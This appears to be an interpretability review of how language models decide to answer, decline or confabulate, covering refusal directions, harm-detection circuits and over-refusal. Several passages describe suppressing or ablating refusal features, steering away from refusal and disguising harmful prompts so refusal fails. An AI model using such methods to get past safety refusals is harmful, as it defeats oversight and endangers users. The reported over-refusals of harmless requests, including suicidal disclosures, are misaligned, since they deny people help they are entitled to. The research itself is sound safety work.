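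On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answers also lie slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the layer-15 direction than those it declines (−1.82 against −1.47). We'd expect the opposite if this direction controlled refusals. This is only a correlation, however, and *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that steering along a direction for unanswerability can make a model abstain. Such a signal can affect behaviour, even if it often doesn't without steering.

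This apparent gap between detection and refusal should be treated with caution because SelfAware has the same problem as KUQ. Wording alone separates its two classes with an AUROC of 0.94, so the classifier may be detecting the style of the question rather than an internal signal that the question has no answer.

The model also declined 27% of the *answerable* questions, slightly more than the share of unanswerable questions it declined. Many answerable questions in SelfAware come from trivia datasets, so some of these refusals may be sensible responses to facts the model couldn't recall. The unanswerable questions include "Did we invent math or discover it?", which a model can discuss without making anything up. A model that declined when it couldn't recall a fact and discussed open questions freely would produce roughly this pattern, whether its default was to answer or to decline.

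The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B varies greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 27% | 24% |
| KUQ | 29% | 65% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 34% | 74% |
| MuSiQue | 74% | 98% |

The figures for the last three datasets come from the margins that Nguyen and colleagues measured, while for SelfAware another model judged the full replies. KUQ and SelfAware contain similar questions but have different figures, which suggests that the scoring or the prompt also matters. Ferrando and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined most questions about unknown entities. Whether the model answers or declines by default therefore depends on the type of prompt.

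### When Qwen3-1.7B declines

Kazei's evidence for an answering default is more direct. He built ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some concern well-known facts, some obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and some events after the model's training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode turned off, gave these replies:

| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
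|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff. The model didn't decline any questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of them wrong. For example, it named Jean-Pierre Jeunet as the director of *Three Colors: Blue*, which Krzysztof Kieślowski directed. Kazei calls such errors confabulations and concludes that the model refuses because a question appears to be about something recent, not because it is uncertain about the answer.

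A recent date can't fully explain the refusals, since the model answered most of the later questions. Among the later questions that it either declined or got wrong, a classifier using the model's activations predicted with 87% accuracy which ones it would decline, compared with 77% for the best classifier using only the question text. Something inside the model therefore affects refusals beyond the wording features that Kazei tested.

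The dataset also makes recent dates look especially important. Of the 488 later questions, 330 come from files that Kazei designed to elicit refusals, and nearly all the later questions mention a year. One reply counted as a refusal, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", is a false statement rather than an admission of ignorance. When Google's Gemini regraded the replies using web search, it classified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

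The obscure questions are not a good test of unfamiliar names either. One asks for the 27th US president, and others mention famous awards and films. If Qwen had a "known" signal that suppressed refusals, we'd expect it to misfire on these questions, as a similar signal may have done when Haiku was asked about Karpathy.

PopQA asks about entities that range from famous to very obscure, yet Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of its questions, compared with 62.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. If Qwen had a strong default refusal, recognition would have to suppress it on nearly every question, including those about very obscure entities. A simpler explanation is that Qwen usually answers unless something triggers a refusal.

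This may not hold for the whole Qwen family. In an example from Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was asked who played an invented film character. It wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the character, and it gave no name. The question contained no date, but this model was larger and had its reasoning mode on.

### Pushing Qwen towards and away from refusal

Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B with a direction that separates its refusals from its wrong answers. He added or subtracted this direction after the last layer, only at the final token of the prompt, then let the model write the rest of its reply normally. The strengths below are relative to the length of the residual-stream vector, with 30 questions in each row:

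| Original reply | Pushed away from refusal (1.2×) | Pushed towards refusal (0.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% declined | 30% declined |
| Declined | 77% wrong, 17% declined | 100% declined |
| Correct | 93% correct | 57% correct |

Pushing the model away from refusal mostly produced confabulations and left its correct answers intact. When the model refused, it apparently couldn't have given the correct answer. We would expect this result if answering were the default, but also if the model had a default-and-inhibit circuit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's refusal about Batkin, the model guessed "Chess".

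When the activations were pushed the other way, 97% of replies to questions the model had originally got wrong began with a word typical of its refusals, but only 30% went on to decline. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by forcing the model to start with such a word, without changing any activations. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, and the refusals seem to result from the model's habit of continuing from that word.

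He then looked for features that distinguish refusals from confabulations, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. One feature promotes "As" and was active on every refusal. Adding its direction made the model start with a refusal word on all 30 wrong answers he tested. He found no comparable feature for confabulation, and the features most associated with wrong answers concerned their topic, phrasing or format.

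Kazei takes this to mean that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt to answer when the model lacks the fact. That may be right, but the missing feature is weak evidence for it. The dictionary was trained on the base model rather than the chat model, and it explains only about half of the variance in these activations.

The layer also matters, because activations just before the output mostly reflect the next word. Qwen's refusals nearly all start the same way, so they are likely to share a feature there, whereas its wrong answers start with many different words. We'd expect this difference whether answering or declining was the default in earlier layers.

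### A reversed default or a different stage

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, the reverse of Haiku and Gemma 2. He groups Llama 3.2 3B with those two because it declined 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that declining is the default, since a model that answers by default would also refuse often if its trigger for declining were very sensitive. The evidence that Gemma 2's known-entity feature suppresses a default refusal is also weak, because natural changes to that feature had no clear effect on refusals. The grouping is better explained by how readily the models decline, which may partly reflect Llama 3's factuality training.

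Some of the disagreement with the Haiku study comes from using "default" in two senses. Let $g$ be the strength of the model's best guess and $r$ the strength of its tendency to decline, so that the model declines when $r > g$. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether $r$ is above zero before the model has any specific evidence. Nguyen and colleagues and Kazei mostly measured which of the two is larger at the output.

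Both claims can be true of the same model. Suppose that $r = 0.5$ and $g = 0.6$ when there is no specific evidence. The push to decline is then on by default, and recognising a name could suppress it further, yet the model still answers. A small increase in $r$ or decrease in $g$ would make it decline, so two models with the same circuit could differ in whether they answer by default.

The evidence doesn't establish a reversed default in the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Their method discards constant contributions, and a circuit like Haiku's could produce both the early build-up and the ablation result. The case is better for Qwen3-1.7B, mainly because it so rarely declines on PopQA. Its default behaviour is very probably to answer ordinary factual questions.

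It is unclear whether Qwen also has a weak push to decline. Kazei's "As" feature was active on 49% of its wrong answers, which might reflect a default refusal too weak to prevent an answer. But 61% of those wrong answers concerned events after the cutoff, so a recent date could have activated the feature instead. Checking how often the feature is active on the 156 wrong answers about earlier events would help distinguish these explanations.

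## How training sets the default response

The two main stages of training a language model reward opposite responses to a question the model can't answer. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost always goes on to name a sport, so a model with no information about Batkin predicts best by spreading its probability over plausible sports rather than admitting ignorance. Haiku's "Pickleball" was a guess of this kind.

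Assistant training then rewards the model for declining when it lacks the information. If a developer left this out, or rewarded declining only on certain questions, guessing would probably remain the default. This may partly explain why Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B behave so differently.

### The fallback for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general account of where the default comes from. On finetuning examples about things the base model knows, the model can use that knowledge to produce the target response. On unfamiliar examples it has nothing useful to retrieve, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of response such examples usually have. The best response of this kind is a "blind guess":

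$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target response or reward for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will default to $P_{\text{unf}}$ on any new unfamiliar question.

"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" reports experiments that finetuned Llama 2 7B in several ways. One experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and spread the correct answers to unfamiliar training examples evenly over A, B, C and D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions also approached an even spread. When half of the unfamiliar examples had the answer B and half had C, the predictions for the least familiar questions approached 50% B and 50%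 C, whatever the right answer was.

On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three models:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question, and gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and did so more often as test questions became less familiar.
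- The third saw just as many "I don't know" responses, but on randomly chosen questions. Its refusals didn't depend on familiarity.

The third model, a control, shows that a model's response to unfamiliar questions depends on which training questions receive refusals, not on how many refusals the training data contains.

The same account covers reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and receives rewards for them. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, its expected reward for guessing is

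$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

When declining also earned −3, guessing was better for any $p$ above zero, and the trained model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining earned 0, declining was better for any $p$ below 0.6, and the trained model declined to answer them.

Reward models, which score other models' responses, have the same weakness. If their unfamiliar training examples mostly have high scores, they will overrate claims they can't check. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model on responses from Llama 2 7B itself, whose unfamiliar claims are mostly false. When they used it to train a model to write biographies, 64% of the model's claims were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% with supervised training alone.

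### Later tests of the account

The 2024 paper *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* measures how training a model to say "I don't know" affects its accuracy and how often it answers. A model trained on the answers to questions it hadn't known scored 43.0% on test questions if training stopped early, and 38.8% if training continued until the model had fitted the data. With "I don't know" in place of those answers, the model answered 58.7% of test questions when training stopped early and got 61.8% of these right. Longer training left this accuracy unchanged but reduced the share of questions answered to 55.6%.

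The accuracy figures overstate the benefit of the refusals because they leave out the questions the model skips. The trained model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43% for the first model. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, assuming the first model attempted everything.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) offers two explanations for why models finetuned to say "I don't know" can learn to decline questions they could have answered. A model may learn the answer to a question during finetuning while the question's training label is still "I don't know". Questions with similar activations in the model can also have opposite labels.

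Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) partly addresses these. Models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions the base model knew little about gave that response less often the more the base model knew about the question. This fits a "known" signal that varies in degree, as Haiku's does.

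The strongest later support comes from reinforcement learning. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Since a wrong answer cost no more than declining, the account predicts guessing. They also tried replacing 10% of the problems with versions that had no answer, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often the models then declined unanswerable questions:

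| Model | Maths, standard training | Maths, with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, standard training | SelfAware, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The transfer from maths to SelfAware's general questions is impressive, but the answerable questions in this comparison were all maths problems. The training might therefore have made the models decline ordinary factual questions too often. The smallest model barely changed on maths, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish problems with missing information from complete ones.

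*AbstentionBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, a model series with a released version from each stage of training. Training on example responses and then on preferences between responses mostly improved the models' ability to decline unanswerable questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced that ability.

Researchers disagree about how far a trained refusal spreads to new subjects. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method for teaching models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, reported that the ability carried over between tasks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other work in which it generalised poorly across domains and models. Refusal rates also depend on the starting model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models on questions that an image didn't contain enough evidence to answer. After training with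 the same preference method, two InternVL3 models refused 31% and 40% of these questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 89%.

### Llama 3's factuality training

Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 largely in line with what this account implies. Kazei describes a stage that probes the model's knowledge, finds questions it answers confidently but wrongly, and generates refusals for it to learn from. These questions include hard cases that training only on obscure names would miss, where the model recognises a name but gets the answer wrong, as in Haiku's Karpathy error.

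Llama models behave as though this stage worked. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented entity, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40%. Kazei also found that activations in Llama 3.2 3B predicted unusually well whether its answer would be correct. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a classifier using these activations beat the best classifier using only the prompt by 21 to 25 percentage points. That margin was 5.7 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B's on PopQA and 2.2 times as large on TriviaQA.

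Kazei says the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no stage comparable to Llama's factuality stage. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote Gemma 2's developers as saying that training data encouraging refusals improved factuality. Gemma 2 2B still makes up answers about most invented entities, so including some refusals in the training data evidently isn't enough to prevent this. The models also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would retrain Llama without the factuality stage.

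Kang's control experiment suggests a possible explanation for why Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about events after its training cutoff. If the refusals in its training data were mostly about recent events, a recent date would have been a better cue for refusing than unfamiliarity. The same kind of training could then produce a triggered response, though this is speculative.

### What finetuning adds and what it reuses

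Finetuning could create new features for declining to answer or connect existing features to new responses. Ferrando and colleagues favour the second explanation because entity features found in the base version of Gemma 2 can steer refusals in the chat version. This shows that the chat model still responds to those features, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary refusals depend on them, because the features had little effect at their natural values.

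*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found nearly the same cosine between its detection and refusal directions in base Gemma 2 2B (0.1197) and the chat model (0.1200). Both directions come from the output weights for selected words, so the match shows only that finetuning hardly changed those weights, although the paper takes it as evidence that pretraining sets the geometry.

The activations changed a great deal. In the base model, real entities were 23.2 units further towards the cautious end of the detection direction than invented ones. In the chat model, invented entities were 49.8 units further towards that end than real ones. Finetuning must have changed the computation that leads up to the output, even though it barely changed the output weights.

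Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that exist only after finetuning. They trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes two models at once, on layer 13 of base and chat Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has one activation but a separate output direction for each model, $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. They compared the lengths of these directions:

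$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means only the chat model uses it. Of 73,728 features, 62,373 were shared and 134 were specific to the chat model. The chat-specific features included one for requests with missing information, one for information the model can't access, and others for harmful requests.

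About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a dialogue. We'd expect a default tied to the dialogue format to be active on these tokens, but a feature that depends on the user's question could be active there too.

This is good evidence that finetuning adds something, but not that it creates these features from scratch. Minder and colleagues can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Their earlier type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained. Their steering examples used harm-related features, so we don't know whether the missing-information feature causes knowledge refusals.

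Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that finetuning treats truthfulness and refusal differently. They trained a classifier on base Llama 3.1 8B to separate true from false statements on various topics, then tested it on the Instruct model's activations for statements about cities, a topic left out of its training. It was 96% accurate, slightly better than a classifier trained on the Instruct model itself. A direction for refusing harmful requests transferred much less well. These are the Instruct model's refusal rates when Du and colleagues added or removed a direction taken from each model:

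| Source of the direction | Harmless prompts, direction added | Harmful prompts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |
| Tülu 3 model finetuned on example responses | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct model | 100% | 1% |

The base direction did work in the Tülu model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 85%. The Tülu direction also worked well in the Instruct model, although the two models were finetuned differently. Their training may still have been similar enough to lead them to the same solution, or both may have built on something in their shared base model that the base refusal direction didn't capture.

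Finetuning can also strengthen an existing mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied why Llama 3.1 8B agrees with users' stated opinions. The ten attention heads with the strongest early effect in the Instruct model averaged 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model.

### How similar training could produce separate circuits

Kang's account predicts which response a model falls back on, but not the wiring behind it. Suppose the model declines whenever $b + uU - wK$ is above zero, with the same symbols as before. Training then requires $b+u>0$ on unfamiliar questions and $b-w<0$ on familiar ones. The result depends on which signals pretraining has made available:

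| Available signal | What training requires | Resulting circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Only "known" ($u=0$) | $b>0$ and $w>b$ | Declining is the default, and recognition suppresses it |
| Only "unknown" ($w=0$) | $b<0$ and $u>-b$ | Answering is the default, and unfamiliarity triggers a refusal |
| Both | $b+u>0$ and $b-w<0$ | Either, since $b$ can be positive or negative |

Base Gemma 2 has features for both signals, so we can't predict the wiring from the training objective alone. Other training examples narrow the options, because an assistant also learns to write poems and edit emails, which doesn't require recalling facts about a name. If neither signal is active on these requests, $b$ must be negative for them. A push to decline that is present in every dialogue can therefore work only if something else suppresses or outweighs it on these tasks.

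The same reasoning applies to other behaviours. Developers train models to decline harmful requests as well as questions they can't answer, and may also train them to deny having certain internal states. In each case, one stock response suits most prompts of a broad class, and the model must learn to recognise the exceptions. Training could produce a separate default and inhibitor for each behaviour, built from different features. Finding a default and an inhibitor in two behaviours is therefore only weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

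Separate training doesn't guarantee separate circuits either, because a new refusal can reuse parts of an older one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models on safety refusals and knowledge refusals in sequence. Training on safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both. The study suggests that safety training can suppress responses broadly when knowledge-refusal training follows it. A shared refusal mechanism could cause this, but the second round of training could also have disrupted what the model learned in the first. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing one kind of refusal inside a trained model and measuring the effect on the other.

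## Refusal of harmful requests

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, though it will write one for either chemical alone. As with Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, two wirings could explain this. Recognising the danger may trigger the refusal, or a push to refuse may be present in every dialogue until something about a harmless request suppresses it. The earlier formula fits once we change the signals:

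$$r = \max(0,\; b + uH - wB)$$

Here $H$ is a signal that the request is harmful, and $B$ is a signal that it is benign, such as recognition of an ordinary task like translation. The benign-suppression hypothesis requires both $b$ and $w$ to be positive. If harm triggers the refusal, $b$ is zero or negative and $u$ is positive.

Training gives some reason to expect that models answer by default and refuse when they detect harm. Most requests to an assistant are harmless, so answering is usually appropriate. A signal for benign requests would also have to cover poems, recipes, code and every other harmless topic, while a signal for harm can cover a narrower range.

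### How Haiku refuses the bleach-and-ammonia request

Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" that begins Haiku's apology. The attribution graph has roughly these steps:

1. Features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals.
2. The danger features activate "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in dialogues.
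3. The harmful-request features activate features for the assistant refusing.
4. The refusal features promote the word "I".

Features for the dialogue format also contribute. The graph shows no inhibition of the refusal, but the assistant and refusal features do inhibit a group of features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this inhibition results from strong training towards the "default refusal", meaning the stock apology that Haiku gives instead of a warning. "Default" here describes the form of the refusal, so it isn't evidence that Haiku is ready to refuse every request.

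They then suppressed three groups of features in turn, at strengths of −2× or −3×:

| Group suppressed | Effect on later groups | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | Fell to between 0% and 55% of normal | Complied, then added a warning |
| Harmful request | Fell to between 48% and 88% | Resembled a public safety notice |
| Dialogue format | The two lowest fell to 2% and 16% | Gave an immediate warning |

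These strengths are much weaker than the −10× and −20× used in the known-answer circuit, so the identified features probably carry more of the relevant signal. The results suggest that this refusal needs both a recognised danger and the dialogue format. But they don't rule out a constant push towards refusal, because negative strengths can suppress a refusal that would remain if the features were only set to zero.

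In one case, Haiku began to explain how to make a bomb because it hadn't connected the word "bomb" with a request to make one. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at that point, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peaks on a direct request. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a "make a bomb" feature, the harmful-request features became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely response.

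This is what we'd expect if harm triggers refusal, because the model would then answer whenever it failed to detect the harm. If refusal were the default, a benign signal would also have had to suppress it. The graph shows no such signal, but it omits inactive features, so it couldn't show a refusal feature that had been suppressed.

### From particular dangers to harmful requests in general

Lindsey and colleagues produced attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts to see whether the pattern extended beyond one prompt. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were also strongly connected in the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how features interact across prompts in general.

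Tracing those weights back from a general harmful-request feature led to features for particular subjects, including assassination, blackmail and criminals. Features for specific harms are active mostly on ordinary text and have positive links to the harmful-request features. The influential features also formed several loose groups by meaning, so the mechanism seems more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

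All 200 prompts in the survey were harmful, so it could not have found a benign suppressor, however strong. A feature active only on harmless requests would be inactive on every one of these prompts and would not appear in the graphs.

Experiments on other models also support the positive link from harm to refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing harm-related features reduced the activity of features more closely tied to refusal by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%.

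Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning then connects these to general harmful-request features and to refusal. This is plausible, but the scarcity of refusal features is weak evidence for it, because a dictionary trained on few refusals is unlikely to learn a feature for them even if the model represents refusals well.

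Some base models also refuse harmful requests before any chat finetuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a direction taken from a chat model can induce or prevent refusals in the base version of that model. In LLaMA 1 7B, by contrast, finetuning seemed to add new or different refusal mechanisms. That model's training data predates ChatGPT, so later base models may have learned some of their refusals from ChatGPT's replies in their training text.

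### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models.

Two studies from 2025 complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that a cone, which contains every mixture of several basic directions, describes refusal better than a single line. A model can therefore have more than one independent direction that produces a refusal. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models use different directions to represent whether a request is harmful and whether they will refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

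A direction computed by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones can easily mix harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful prompts are usually also the ones the model refuses. As in the comparison of known and unknown names, the subtraction also cancels any constant contribution to refusal, so a harm signal $H$ that raises refusal looks the same as a benign signal $B$ that lowers it. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt's activations could cause a refusal by supplying $H$ or by removing $B$.

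### Rebuilding the refusal signal from 699 links

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct builds up its refusal direction by layer 15. They ran the model on harmful prompts, first normally and then with the direction removed throughout the model. They then searched for the links between components that could restore the model's normal position along that direction.

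They scored a candidate circuit $C$ in two ways:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C\text{ only}) - m(\text{removed})}{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{removed})}, \qquad N(C) = \frac{m(\text{normal}) - m(C\text{ disrupted})}{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{removed})}$$

Here $m$ is the measured signal, $F$ is the share of it that the circuit restores by itself, and $N$ is the share lost when only the circuit is disrupted. On 64 new prompts, a connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate links had an $F$ of 98.8% and an $N$ of 93.9%.

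The researchers tested behaviour with a separate, larger set of the 3,000 highest-scoring links. The model normally refused 94% of the prompts. It refused 95% when only these links kept their normal values, and 20% when only they were disrupted. Disrupting random circuits of the same size barely changed a related measure, the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt.

Restoring each prompt token's position along the refusal direction at layer 15, a single number per token, recovered 94% of the log-odds lost by disrupting the 3,000 links. A single direction therefore carries most of the signal in this experiment. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that this doesn't show that all natural refusals are one-dimensional. They also note that the circuit rebuilds a signal they had removed, and the model may first form that signal differently.

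Both runs use the same harmful prompt, so a constant push towards refusal doesn't cancel out. The 699 links could therefore include some that carry this push, mixed in with links that respond to harm. The comparison includes no benign request, so it can't show what a benign request would suppress. A more direct test would be to apply the method to harmless prompts and look for components that push against the refusal direction.

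### Detecting harm and routing it to a refusal

If models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, something must connect the two. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for this connection in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, using both harmful requests and politically sensitive questions.

In Qwen3-8B, a signal for sensitive content forms in layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, attends to the sensitive word and writes a signal that later heads amplify, pushing the model towards refusal. On matched harmless questions, the gate attends mostly to punctuation. Phi and Gemma have a similar sequence at different locations. Disabling the gate reduced the contributions of five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

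The gate is only a small part of the mechanism. Replacing its activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on a harmless one removed 1% to 8% of the measured difference between the prompts, depending on the model. In Phi, human annotators counted 33 refusals out of 33 normally and 32 with the gate disabled. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8, so control over refusal is widely distributed.

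Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 political questions, so its circuit mostly reflects a push towards refusal that didn't determine the reply.

Frank's best evidence for a trigger comes from restoring the gate's activation. When harmful prompts were disguised so that Phi's early layers barely detected their content, an automated count found no refusals in its 120 replies. Inserting the gate's activation from the undisguised prompts restored 58 refusals. The same kind of experiment restored none in Qwen, though Qwen rarely refused the undisguised prompts either.

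Because these measurements compare sensitive prompts with harmless ones, a head that pushes against refusal only on harmless prompts would get the same score as one that pushes towards refusal only on sensitive prompts. The gate head attends to the sensitive word, so it more likely pushes towards refusal on sensitive prompts, but other heads could still be suppressing refusal on harmless ones.

An earlier study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), examined political censorship in nine models from five developers and found that the connection between detecting a topic and responding to it differed between developers and models. Over three generations of one model family, refusals fell to zero while the models increasingly steered the narrative. Training therefore seems to determine how a model responds to a detected topic, much as Kazei suggests that it determines the default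 response to factual questions.

### When models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, is a natural test of whether models refuse by default unless benign signals suppress the refusal. If they do, over-refusals should occur when those signals are missing or weak. If signs of harm trigger refusal instead, over-refusals should be false positives, probably caused by alarming words.

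Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B across tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. One prompt asks for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Answering requires only judging the sentence's tone.

The model's activations cluster by task, and requests it wrongly refuses lie among the requests it answers for the same task. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the separation between tasks was 0.45, while the separation between refused and answered requests within a task was 0.17. The model therefore still represents the harmless task when it refuses.

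This is weak evidence against the idea that recognising an ordinary task suppresses refusal, because the recognition is apparently present and the refusal happens anyway. But when $H$ and $B$ are both 1, the formula gives a refusal whenever $b+u$ is greater than $w$, so alarming words could outweigh the benign signal. A group of similar activations also doesn't show that any particular suppressing feature is active.

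The directions for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and for refusing harmful requests are only partly aligned. The cosine between their averages was 0.41 at layer 17, and over-refusal directions varied from task to task. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests reduced both kinds of refusal, but it reduced over-refusals less. A shared trigger may cause some over-refusals, and task-specific mechanisms may cause others.

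Haiku answers "How do I detect a bomb?" but refuses when the word is spelled "B O M B", and its refusal wrongly implies that the user wants to make one. In an April 2025 update from Anthropic, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey investigated a closely related prompt and found that harmful-request features were active. They traced those features back mostly to error nodes, so they couldn't explain the refusal from the graph.

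A "bomb" feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it is more active on the ordinary question, which Haiku answers. Something else must therefore distinguish that question from the spelled-out version. The unusual spelling may add a signal of harm, perhaps because it resembles prompts that Haiku learned to refuse. Alternatively, the ordinary question may contain a benign signal that the spelled-out version lacks. This would fit benign suppression, but Chen and Lindsey didn't identify such a signal.

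Some over-refusals seem to depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, whom a refusal to engage can harm. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21–28% of the disclosures, depending on the dataset. A refusal direction computed from general harmful and harmless instructions, none about suicide or self-harm, predicted these refusals and contributed to them.

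Guidance written with clinicians lowered both the refusal rate and the risks in the replies. Directly suppressing refusal increased engagement but didn't reliably make the replies safer. The guidance might act as a benign signal that inhibits refusal, or it might change how the model interprets the disclosure, so that it produces a weaker harm signal.

### Does a benign request inhibit a standing refusal?

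None of these studies shows an inhibitory link from features of benign requests to a standing refusal. On the four tests for a default-and-inhibit circuit, the evidence is as follows:

| Test | Evidence for benign suppression |
|---|---|
| Push to refuse without evidence of harm | Dialogue features contribute to refusals of harmful prompts, but there is no measurement on neutral requests |
| Inhibitory link from benign features | None shown |
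| Refusal returns after removing benign features | No direct test |
| Refusal disappears after adding benign features | Clinicians' guidance lowers refusal, but no study identifies a benign feature behind this |

The evidence for a harm trigger is considerably better than the evidence for a constant push toward refusal. Features for particular dangers have positive links to harmful-request features, suppressing these features weakens refusal, and restoring a missing harm signal can bring refusal back. A triggered response is therefore the best current description of safety refusals in the models studied, although a smaller constant push could also exist.

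Finding a feature that lowers refusal wouldn't be enough to overturn this conclusion. The feature might weaken the harm signal or strengthen the competing answer without inhibiting the refusal features. Even if it did inhibit them, it could be suppressing a refusal that something had triggered, rather than one that was on by default.

The wirings differ on harmless requests, where $H=0$. If researchers remove the benign signal, a suppressed default gives $r=b>0$, while the veto circuit still gives $r=0$. Maskey and colleagues report that harmless requests still produced no refusals after they removed the refusal direction. This result does little to distinguish the wirings, because the intervention removed part of the refusal mechanism itself and could have prevented a suppressed refusal from returning.

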